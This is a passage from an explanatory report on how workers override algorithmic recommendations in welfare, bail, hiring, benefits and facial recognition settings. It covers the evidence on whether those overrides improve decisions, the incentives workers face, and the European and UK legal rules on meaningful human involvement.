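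| Reason for letting the person search alone | Cases | Difference from 55.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Already has some work or will start a job soon | 1,164 | +23.5 points |
| Caseworker expects the person to find work | 502 | +6.8 points |
| Sits on a company's board | 448 | −17.5 points |
| Already gets help from a body funded by employers and unions | 295 | −16.5 points |
| Declined the offer | 195 | −32.0 points |

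Nearly three-quarters of these cases involved a job, a board seat or help from elsewhere, any of which normally made a person ineligible. The caseworkers were applying rules the software did not take into account, so these overrides are weak evidence of whether they disagreed with its prediction.

The 502 cases based on the caseworker's own forecast are a better test of whether caseworkers know something the profile misses. These people found work somewhat more often than expected, so the caseworkers seem to have had some skill. But the comparison is rough, because most people recommended for job search assistance had been unemployed for at least six months, unlike the average jobseeker. Caseworkers could have insisted when people declined help, and the poor results in those cases suggest that some of these people needed it.

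Most overrides went in the other direction, from searching alone to intensive support, and caseworkers did not have to give a reason for those. Rambjer suggests that caseworkers were trying to pick people who would benefit from a programme but could not tell who they were. Many of these decisions may instead have followed no consistent aim. Experience does not seem to have helped much, since caseworkers who did better than the software had not been in the job significantly longer than the others. They overrode it slightly less often, in 12.2 per cent of cases compared with 13.9 per cent for the others.

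The evidence on whether overrides reduce bias is mixed. The software recommended a programme for 16.1 per cent of immigrants and 6.6 per cent of people born in Sweden, a larger gap than their job prospects justified. Caseworkers narrowed the gap to 15.3 and 12.7 per cent, mainly by sending more Swedish-born people to programmes. More frequent overrides were associated with lower employment among the Swedish-born and no clear change among immigrants. The software also recommended programmes slightly more often for women than for men, but caseworkers assigned them to 14.3 per cent of men and 12.3 per cent of women, which Rambjer counts as a new bias against women.

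## Whether overrides improve decisions

Swedish caseworkers made decisions slightly worse on average when they overrode their software, even though the software was not very good. This can happen even to a worker who is good at spotting the software's mistakes, because every override also risks replacing a correct recommendation with a wrong one.

### Errors corrected and errors added

The net benefit of a set of overrides is

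net benefit = (machine errors corrected × cost of each) − (correct outputs spoiled × cost of each)

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. A worker overrides 60 per cent of the wrong ones and only 10 per cent of the 900 correct ones. She targets errors well, but she corrects 60 errors and adds 90, so accuracy falls from 90 to 87 per cent.

Like the imaginary worker who checked face matches, she stops improving decisions once the software is accurate enough, which in her case is about 86 per cent. An employer who upgrades the software without changing the override rules can therefore turn a useful check into a harmful one.

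This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. But if every recommendation is to stop someone's benefit, a worker who overrides a wrong recommendation lets an honest claimant keep their income, while one who overrides a correct recommendation causes the office to pay someone who is not entitled to the money.

| Harm of wrongly stopping a benefit | Harm of wrongly paying one | Net benefit of the same 150 overrides |
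|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60 − 90 = −30 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 90 − 90 = 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 180 − 90 = +90 |
| 1 | 3 | 60 − 270 = −210 |

An office that considers wrongly stopping a benefit three times as harmful as wrongly paying one is better off with this worker, even though she makes its decisions less accurate.

The formula leaves out the time that overrides take. It also assumes only two options, so reversing a wrong recommendation always gives the right answer. With three options, as in Sweden, a caseworker can replace one wrong answer with another.

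### Outcomes that nobody sees

To apply the formula to real decisions, researchers have to know which recommendations were wrong, but the decision often prevents them from finding out. If a judge jails a defendant whom the software recommended releasing, nobody learns how the defendant would have behaved if released. Likewise, if a manager turns down a job applicant, nobody learns how well the applicant would have done the job.

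The missing outcomes also make some overrides look better than others. Suppose a judge jails 100 people against the software's advice, and only 10 of them would have committed a crime if released. The court's records will show 100 people in jail and no crimes, as if every override had been right. If she instead releases 100 people against the advice, every arrest among them will count against her.

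So many outcomes can be missing that the data are useless. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied American bail judges, who decide whether defendants wait for trial in jail or at home. When the researchers filled in the missing outcomes with best-case and worst-case guesses, they found that the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0 to 98 per cent.

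Overrides are also hard to evaluate when the software predicts something other than what the worker has to decide. A judge passing sentence can weigh several aims, while the software may predict only one of them, such as the risk of another crime. An override that looks like a mistake by the software's measure may serve one of the other aims. Similarly, a useful visit to a family can look needless if the only measure is whether the child later enters care. Bail decisions in the city that Angelova and her colleagues studied are a cleaner test, because judges there may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again, and the algorithm predicts the same two things.

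### Bail judges and a risk score

The bail study covered 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm scored defendants on facts such as age, charges and criminal record, and recommended jail for the riskiest 16 per cent. Judges overrode it in 18 per cent of cases. They released more than half of the people it recommended jailing and overrode 12 per cent of its recommendations to release.

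The court assigned cases to judges roughly at random, so all the judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone, and how those defendants behaved gives a good idea of how the people stricter judges jailed would have behaved if released. Angelova and colleagues used this to estimate how many defendants would have missed court or been arrested if the algorithm had chosen whom to release. They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, so that leniency alone did not make a judge look unskilled.

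Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their overrides added 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent, to the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm.

The study also estimates, with less certainty, that 69 per cent of the judges did worse than if they had released people at random (the standard error is 14 points). Among the people judges released, 15.9 per cent missed court or were arrested, compared with an estimated 14.7 per cent if the judges had released everyone. The two rates are close and the second is an extrapolation, so they are weak evidence that the people judges jailed were lower-risk than the people they released. It is safer to conclude that many judges did little better than chance.

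The comparison with the algorithm is more robust. Its result changed little when the researchers relied less on extrapolation, counted only new arrests, or gave more weight to serious crimes.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote. The rate of missed court dates and new arrests barely changed, so public pressure did not make the judges more accurate.

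### Hiring managers and a job test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, found a similar pattern at 15 companies hiring for low-skilled service jobs, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers could see the rating but could hire anyone they liked.

New employees stayed about 25 per cent longer once a workplace had introduced the test. That mattered to these companies because half of their workers left within 99 days, after several weeks of paid training. But managers often made exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant over a green one. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average hired people who left 6 to 7 per cent sooner.

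Managers who made many exceptions might have had weak green applicants to choose from. To check, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom managers passed over one month but who started work in a later one, so that some of the missing outcomes could be observed. Compared with the red applicants hired ahead of them, passed-over greens stayed about 14 per cent longer and passed-over yellows about 12 per cent longer. The gap between passed-over greens and the yellows hired ahead of them was only 4 per cent and could be due to chance.

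In the six companies with data on output per hour, managers who made more exceptions did not appear to hire more productive people, so there is no evidence that they were giving up some loyalty for faster workers.

The data did not record job offers, so if a green applicant turned down a job and a yellow one took it, the manager appears to have made an exception. The main result held when the researchers looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely to have happened. The findings may not extend to complex jobs, where an interviewer can learn more that a test would miss.

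### Experiments with officials

Field studies can measure whether overrides help, but they are less useful for finding out what prompts workers to override. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants played school board members who had to let one of three new teachers go. Each teacher had a written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance, and the teacher with the lowest score never had the worst evaluation. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had produced the scores and others that human experts had. In two of the experiments, the lowest-scoring teacher had either a typically Dutch or a Moroccan surname.

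| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the experts' score | Followed a low score for a teacher with a Dutch name | Followed a low score for a teacher with a Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% | Not tested | Not tested |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

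None of the experiments found automation bias, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc defined as following an algorithm more readily than a human expert when other evidence contradicts both. Most participants sided with the written evaluation, whether the score came from an algorithm or a human expert. The participants had no experience with this tool, though, and people who have used a reliable system for years may defer to it more.

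The evidence for selective adherence is weak. It comes only from the second experiment, where the difference between the two names was significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042) but not in the usual two-sided one (p = 0.083). Among civil servants, the difference was in the opposite direction. They took part a few weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, and many mentioned the scandal in their answers. They may have become more alert to discrimination, or wanted to appear so in a survey run by a government-owned panel.

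These experiments can't show whether the overrides improved decisions, because there was no correct answer. The researchers told participants that the score was 95 per cent accurate. If that had been true, people who rejected it about nine times in ten would probably have overridden many good recommendations.

In *‘Just like I thought’* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023), 124 Dutch police officers worked through up to three scenarios with a mock system that advised them on closing off the area around a crime. They too trusted and followed the advice when it agreed with their professional intuition, and explaining the advice did not change their trust. Officers who follow only advice they already agree with make the same decisions they would make without the system. They protect the public from its mistakes, but they don't benefit from its advice when it is right and they are wrong.

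The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist a biased system (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). In the study, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

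Some of the professionals decided alone. Others had help from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality, or from a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed both systems at the same low rate. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time, barely more often than chance. Most of them would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues call this reluctance algorithm aversion.

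The generic AI's bias affected decisions even though participants often overrode it. Participants who decided alone slightly favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also shifted choices against Italians. The high override rate did not prevent this because participants were no more likely to override the discriminatory generic AI than the fair one.

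### When people and software decide together

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people, AI and the two together in many other tasks. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results.

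The outcome depended mainly on whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone. When people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Combinations also did worse in decision tasks, where someone picks from a fixed set of options, than in creative tasks. Most responses to an alert are decisions of this kind. Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference.

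One of the pooled studies shows both patterns with the same experimental design and equally accurate software. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Compared with using the AI alone, adding people therefore led to 17 fewer errors per 100 bird pictures and four more per 100 reviews.

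Results varied greatly between experiments, most of which took place on researchers' own platforms rather than in workplaces. Part of the average loss may also be a statistical artefact, because the better of two measured scores tends to be the luckier one, and comparing the combination with that score makes the combination look worse. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising AI, notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction.

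Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cautions that they predate the most capable language models and may not describe how people work with current systems. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated, continually updated analysis by Vaccaro's team, includes newer studies and finds much the same pattern. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 across 1,955 results. They fell short of whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35, but only 171 results measured the AI alone and so allowed that comparison. The shortfall is larger than in 2024, as one would expect if AI is now better than people at more tasks, but the margins of error overlap.

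People can still improve a language model's results. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports a stock-management experiment in which participants who worked with both a language model and a conventional planning algorithm scored about 10 per cent higher than the better of the two other pairings, which were people with the algorithm and the language model with the algorithm.

### What good overrides have in common

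The bail judges who beat the algorithm differed from the others in how they used information it lacked. Both groups overrode it about as often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. For each group, Angelova and colleagues built a model that imitated the judges using only the facts available to the algorithm. The better judges outperformed their model, so they must have been adding something useful to those facts, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs, so whatever they added was mostly noise.

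In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, although that arrest was not evidence about the next defendant.

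Private information therefore helps only if it is relevant and the worker gives it the right weight. Allegheny's screeners had relevant information because they could read family records that a fault had left out of the score. A judge who has just heard about someone else's violent crime also knows something the algorithm does not, but would make a better decision by ignoring it.

Workers also need to find out whether their overrides were right. The better judges and the Swedish caseworkers who beat their software had no more years of experience than their peers. The hiring managers generally did not supervise the people they had chosen, so they had little chance to notice that those they hired as exceptions left sooner. Professionals in the European study complained that they could not judge the AI or themselves without feedback, and the EU Policy Lab, in *Understanding the impact of Human-AI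 interaction on discrimination* (2025), recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance. The case for feedback is plausible but indirect, because none of these studies gave it to some workers and withheld it from others.

Finally, the worker has to make different mistakes from the machine. People classifying birds could not have improved from 81 to 90 per cent accuracy with the AI's help if it had misclassified all the same pictures. But different mistakes are not enough. If people and software had made independent errors on the hotel reviews, at least one would have been right about 88 per cent of the time. Together they were right only 69 per cent of the time, because the people, who were barely better than guessing, could not tell when to trust themselves.

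## What an override costs the worker, and what the law requires

A worker who correctly suspects that an alert is false may still follow it. Overriding it often takes time, written reasons or a supervisor's approval, and the worker may get the blame if the alert was right. Following it is usually easier, and the worker can say later that the system recommended it.

### The worker's side of the decision

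Let *p* be the chance, in the worker's own estimate, that an alert is correct. If she follows a false alert, she bears a personal cost *F*, such as an awkward apology to a customer. If she overrides an alert, she always bears *c*, the time and trouble of doing so. If the overridden alert was correct, she also bears *M*, the blame for whatever happens next. Her expected costs are

following = (1 − *p*) × *F*

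overriding = *c* + *p* × *M*

Suppose a guard thinks an alert is 80 per cent likely to be false, so *p* is 0.2. In the invented example below, *F* is 2, *c* is 1 and *M* is 20, and either kind of mistake does 10 units of harm to other people.

| The guard's choice | Her cost if the alert is correct | Her cost if it is false | Her expected cost | Expected cost to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the alert | 0 | 2 | 1.6 | 8 |
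| Override it | 21 | 1 | 5 | 2 |

She follows the alert because that is less trouble for her, although it puts four times as much of a burden on other people. She would override it only if she thought the chance that it was correct was below (*F* − *c*) / (*F* + *M*), or about 4.5 per cent. If the paperwork were more trouble than apologising for a false alert, she would follow even an alert she knew to be false.

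Abolishing the paperwork would not change her decision, because she would still face an expected penalty of 4 for overriding. Her employer would also have to reduce the blame for a wrong override from 20 to below 8. Or it could keep the paperwork and hold her responsible for the false alerts she follows, which would change her decision once *F* rose above 6.25.

The model assumes that she cares only about herself, which is unfair to most workers. But with these numbers, she would override the alert only if she cared more than half as much about other people's costs as about her own.

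### Danger, workload and doing nothing

Following an alert can also be the worse choice for the worker. A guard who confronts a violent shoplifter may get hurt, and if that risk adds 5 to the downside of following, overriding has the smaller downside. Most people on the New Zealand supermarkets' watchlist had been violent or abusive, and staff did not approach the person after well over 300 confirmed matches. Staff may have been afraid in some of these cases, but in others the person may have left.

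A heavy workload favours whichever response is quickest. Polish employment counsellors with about five minutes per interview saved time by accepting the profile. For a child protection team, following a high score means opening an investigation, so a busy team saves time by dismissing the score.

Leaving the alert unanswered may burden the guard least. She then fills in no form, and if only one missed offender in ten is ever discovered, her expected blame is just 0.4. Rite Aid's staff recorded no outcome for about two thirds of their alerts, and Polish counsellors could change a jobseeker's answers instead of openly changing the profile. An employer who makes open overrides burdensome may therefore lead workers to hide them, and lose the record of where the software went wrong.

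### Approval, blame and targets

How often workers override can depend heavily on the type of sign-off required. At Sweden's employment service, caseworkers often made overrides that needed only a written reason but never made those that needed a committee's approval, though some may not have wanted to make that kind. But needing approval does not always stop people. In Allegheny County, where a supervisor could approve an exception, staff overrode about a third of the "mandatory" labels.

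The bail judges who followed more recommendations to detain just before an election fit the model well. A judge may lose votes if someone they release commits a violent crime, but few voters hear about a defendant who was jailed needlessly. Bank staff face a similar imbalance, because reporting a customer is safer for them than closing an alert.

Accountability can also make people check more carefully, depending on what they have to answer for. In an experiment published in 2000 by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students did a simulated flight task with an automated aid. Students who expected to justify their accuracy or overall performance showed less automation bias, but those held responsible for their response time did not. A manager who counts closed cases per hour may therefore get quicker decisions without better checks, although results from students in a simulator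 are only a rough guide to how fraud reviewers would behave.

None of this isolates how the consequences of an override for workers affect their decisions, because the workplaces differ in many other ways. Workers may also follow software because they agree with it, and the model can't be used to distinguish those decisions from reluctant ones.

### Staff who warned about Robodebt

In Australia, by contrast, many benefit staff could see errors but had no power to stop them. From 2015 to 2019, the government's Robodebt scheme compared the income that benefit recipients had reported with their tax records. It spread a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights, which created false debts in the same way as Michigan's averaging of quarterly wages.

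Before Robodebt, compliance officers could ask employers for payroll records when the figures did not match. Under the scheme, the department left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips that were years old. More than A$750 million was wrongfully recovered from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). That is an average of about A$2,000 each.

Some employees raised objections before the scheme began. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes how Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the compliance branch, had reservations in 2014 about putting the proposal forward without testing it. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who worked on the debts, later told a public inquiry that she had warned managers and, in 2017, the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell. The scheme continued until November 2019.

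The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in Prime Minister of Australia, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). Macdonald notes that anonymous public servants throughout the report said they had felt silenced when they raised concerns, and that some left the public service. A staff representative told The Canberra Times that members had been "absolutely railroaded".

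A later investigation found that Campbell had breached the public service's code of conduct 12 times. The New Daily (2024) reports that her breaches included failing to respond adequately to whistleblower complaints and creating a culture that prevented scrutiny of the scheme. Gordon de Brouwer, the public service commissioner, also found that she had caused income averaging to resume in August 2017, when she knew or ought to have known that the resulting debts might be inaccurate. Her successor, Renée Leon, breached the code 13 times. The investigators named these two former department heads but not the ten other officials who had breached the code, according to SBS.

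An override would have spared one person a false debt, but a warning like Taylor's could have spared hundreds of thousands if it had led managers to change the averaging method. The employee who gives such a warning takes all the personal risk, though, and her managers decide whether to act on it. Andrew Podger, a former public service commissioner, told The Canberra Times that the service's culture had been moving in the wrong direction for a couple of decades. If he is right, giving frontline staff an override button would not have been enough.

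### Who gets the blame

Senior officials eventually answered for Robodebt, but the person closest to an automated system often gets the blame when it fails. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a worker who had only limited control over the technology takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

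Madeleine Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room did not show the water level directly, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted. Early news reports blamed human error, but the plant's managers had chosen to keep the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe, and had told staff to cut corners when testing valves.

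Elish accepts that the operators' actions contributed to the accident and made it worse, but she objects to explanations that leave out the people who designed the control room or decided how to maintain the plant.

She also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. Police had said the driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She therefore had some responsibility, but Uber had given her the tedious job of watching a car that usually drove itself.

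Organisations that use facial recognition also blame human error, sometimes rightly. Sainsbury's had good grounds to do so when its staff ejected a man the system had not flagged. The evaluator of the New Zealand trial had weaker grounds for blaming human error for all nine wrongful approaches, because some began with a false match.

Ben Green of the University of Michigan describes a similar response from Detroit's police and their supplier in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). After the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams became public, the police chief, James Craig, blamed sloppy investigative work. The investigators did deserve much of the blame, because they had time to look for other evidence. But Craig also said that the facial recognition software would misidentify people about 96 per cent of the time if police used it alone. A checker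 whose approval tripled the odds that a match was correct would raise the share of correct matches only from 4 to 11 per cent, so the department was relying on its investigators for nearly all of the work of identifying suspects.

Elish's argument suggests that following a false alert can hurt a worker far more than the small loss in the payoff table. If the mistake becomes a scandal, her employer may say that she should have checked. Under London's police policy, for example, an alert alone does not justify an arrest, so an officer who makes one on that basis has broken the rules. But scandals are rare. If one false alert in 50 leads to a personal loss of 50, the guard's average loss from following the alert rises from 1.6 to 2.4, which is still less than her loss from overriding it. Workers can therefore have good reason to follow doubtful alerts, even though the few who end up in the news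 suffer badly.

### When a human decision counts as automated

European data protection law treats a decision differently if no person has really made it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links Article 22 to an €825 million fine for Uber.

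An organisation could try to avoid the word "solely" by having an employee approve every result. The European Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score, and the agency argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had said a low score almost always led to a refusal.

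This makes workers' behaviour relevant to whether a system is legal. When staff change fewer than 1 profile in 100, as in Poland, a lawyer could argue that they draw strongly on the software. But staff may also change few profiles because they agree with them, so a court would need to know how they reached their decisions.

In April 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court ruled on a challenge by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber said its employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic.

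An early draft of EU member states' position on changing the GDPR did not include a proposal to weaken Article 22, according to *The Digital Omnibus*, a commentary by the digital-rights group EDRi. The member states settled their position in October 2026 and still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, Lexie White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

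### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain has already loosened its version of the rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards. Inside Privacy reports that the data protection regulator calls the new arrangement a "right of challenge with safeguards".

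A decision counts as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement, according to the Information Commissioner's Office's draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). If such a decision has a significant effect on someone, the organisation must give them information about it and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, and police work comes under separate rules.

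Whether these safeguards apply therefore depends on whether the worker's involvement is meaningful. The law firm Travers Smith, in *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, says a reviewer must have the discretion to alter the decision and do more than rubber-stamp it. According to legal commentary from Chambers, the person must also be able to influence the decision before it takes effect.

It is easier to prove that a worker had authority over a decision, and when they reviewed it, than to prove that they really checked it. HMRC's temporary staff suspended each child benefit payment by hand, but without payroll records they had little reason to disagree with the travel data. To catch a case like that, a test of meaningful involvement would have to cover the evidence available to workers as well as their formal powers.

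Employers often fail to meet even the basic requirement. The regulator engaged with more than 30 of them about automated recruitment and found that they often relied on the tools without effective human oversight, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. In a May impact assessment, the ICO (2026) also noted that meaningful human involvement was implemented inconsistently.

The final guidance on automated decisions will come from a new body, the Information Commission. The government announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) that the Commission took over the regulator's functions on 30 September. The Commission's report *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance as forthcoming in mid-November.

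### The EU's two-person rule

The human oversight rule in the EU's AI Act, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, covers "high-risk" systems, which include many of the tools used in policing, benefits and employment. Suppliers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret the output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. These people must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system.

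When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. According to a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, one of them may be the person operating the system, so a guard who receives an alert would usually need only one colleague to confirm it.

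The value of the second check depends on what "separately" means in practice. A second checker adds nothing if both people make the same errors, as the earlier worked example showed. A colleague who hears "it's him, isn't it?" before looking at the pictures may repeat the first checker's error, so this kind of check only weakly meets the requirement.

The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police may need to act quickly, but a wrong match can do more harm in these settings than in a shop. An exemption for urgent cases would be easier to justify than one that also covers retrospective searches, where investigators have days to find a second reviewer.

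The requirements are also not yet in force for most of the systems discussed here. A law published on EUR-Lex in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as biometric identification, policing, benefits and employment. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A supermarket could therefore keep using an older system without the two-person rule as long as its design stayed much the same, though the GDPR would still apply.

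Article 14 gives workers the power to override but does not protect those who use it. An employer could comply with the article and still require a long form for every override or discipline a worker whose override turned out badly. Experts quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* stress literacy, training and authority. In the payoff model, better training would make the guard more confident that an alert was false, but she would still follow it unless she was almost certain.

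### Does human review legitimise bad software?

Green thinks laws like these can make matters worse. He surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and others require meaningful human input. According to Green, all of them rely on people to oversee algorithms effectively, but the evidence suggests that people can't.

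He also concludes from this that the policies legitimise flawed and controversial software. An agency can answer any criticism of an algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. If that person can't correct the errors, the public gets a false sense of security, and the agency and its supplier can blame the worker when something goes wrong. In 2025 he added that reviewers often have many cases and little time (Hindi, 2025, in *Green*).

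Green wants to shift the burden from the individual worker to the institution. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. It could adopt the system only after democratic review of that justification.

Evidence from frontline work supports much of his first claim, but the claim is too general. Passport staff did no better than untrained people, and most bail judges did worse than the algorithm they overrode. But Allegheny's screeners largely resisted scores that were wrongly low, and the Colorado trial linked teams' use of a score alongside their own judgment to fewer injuries among children. People can oversee software under some conditions, so an agency should have to show that its own staff work under those conditions.

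Michigan's experience gives some reason to doubt the argument that human review does more harm than good. Its unemployment agency accused thousands of people of fraud without any human review, so agencies may adopt bad software even without such review to justify it. Findings that involved staff were wrong about half as often, although the two groups of cases may have differed. Green could accept this and still reply that no agency should run a system that wrongly accuses people 44 per cent of the time, and that staff involvement made the system look more respectable than it was.

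Other scholars question whether error correction is the right test. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that a person may also be there to give reasons, treat the affected person with dignity or slow the process down. A parent accused of benefit fraud may value the chance to explain herself to someone even if that person is no more accurate than the software. But that argument applies only if she gets to speak to someone, and many reviewers of fraud flags never meet the people they judge.

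In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux proposes designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives, with checks on the overseers themselves. He finds that the AI Act pays attention to their competence but offers little guidance on making oversight effective. His approach is compatible with Green's, since an agency could use such checks to produce the evidence that Green demands. The checks would also have to cover managers, because in the Robodebt scheme frontline staff noticed the errors but their superiors kept it going.

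## Changes to the human check that have been tested

If workers follow wrong alerts partly because of how their employer has set up the check, changing the set-up might help. An employer can change how many alerts workers get, what each alert shows, when they see it and what they learn afterwards. Researchers have tested many of these changes, but mostly on volunteers or on professionals working through made-up cases. The table ranks the changes from strongest evidence to weakest. A dash means the evidence is missing or very thin.

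| Change | Result in real workplaces | Result in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Sending fewer, better-chosen alerts | Fewer risky drug combinations in a randomised trial | – |
| Showing the machine's output instead of hiding it | Fewer injuries to children in a randomised trial | Large gain when the machine is right |
| Describing a risk instead of giving an instruction, or warning about errors | – | People follow less wrong advice |
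| Making workers think before they see the answer | – | Mixed |
| Adding explanations | – | No gain on average |
| Telling workers how past alerts turned out | – | Tested only in combination with payment |
| Inserting test cases | Routine at airports | – |
| Requiring reasons for following an alert, or switching off bad sources | – | – |

### Fewer alerts

Hospitals have the longest record of trying to reduce alerts. Their prescribing software warns doctors about problems such as possible drug interactions, and doctors override 49 to 96 per cent of the warnings, according to *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. They often have good reason. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. In the other cases, the doctor was already dealing with the problem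 or it did not matter for that patient.

Alarm fatigue may also play a part. Whether it comes from too little time or from repetition, removing unimportant alerts should make doctors pay more attention to the rest.

In *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring*, Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues (2019) report a trial in nine Dutch intensive care units of software that warned only about high-risk drug combinations. The units switched to the software in random order, and those that had not yet switched served as the comparison. Among 9,887 patients, the switch reduced high-risk combinations by 12 per cent, after adjustment for differences between patients and units (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 18).

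This is the best evidence for any change in the table, because it comes from real decisions and a random schedule. But only five of the nine units already had such alerts. The new software added them in the other four, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from removing alerts. It also counted drug combinations, not harm to patients.

Someone has to choose which alerts to drop, and some of the dropped alerts would have mattered. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that the Dutch researchers published lists of which drug combinations need an alert in intensive care and which don't, which saves other hospitals the work. U.S. Bank, by contrast, set its limit on alerts to suit its staffing.

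An employer can also switch off a single bad source, such as the watchlist picture from the Bronx that set off over 1,000 alerts at Rite Aid. Suppose the software removes a picture after three rejections in a row, and workers reject 70 per cent of false alerts and 10 per cent of true ones. If their decisions are independent, a picture that produces only false alerts will be removed after about six alerts on average, and a picture that produces only true alerts will be removed after about 1,100. The rule works only if workers record their decisions. Rite Aid's staff did so for fewer than 3 per cent of the Bronx picture's alerts, so removing it would have taken about 100 alerts or more. Such a rule does not seem to have been tested. If tired workers rejected alerts out of habit, the rule would also remove good pictures.

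### What the alert shows

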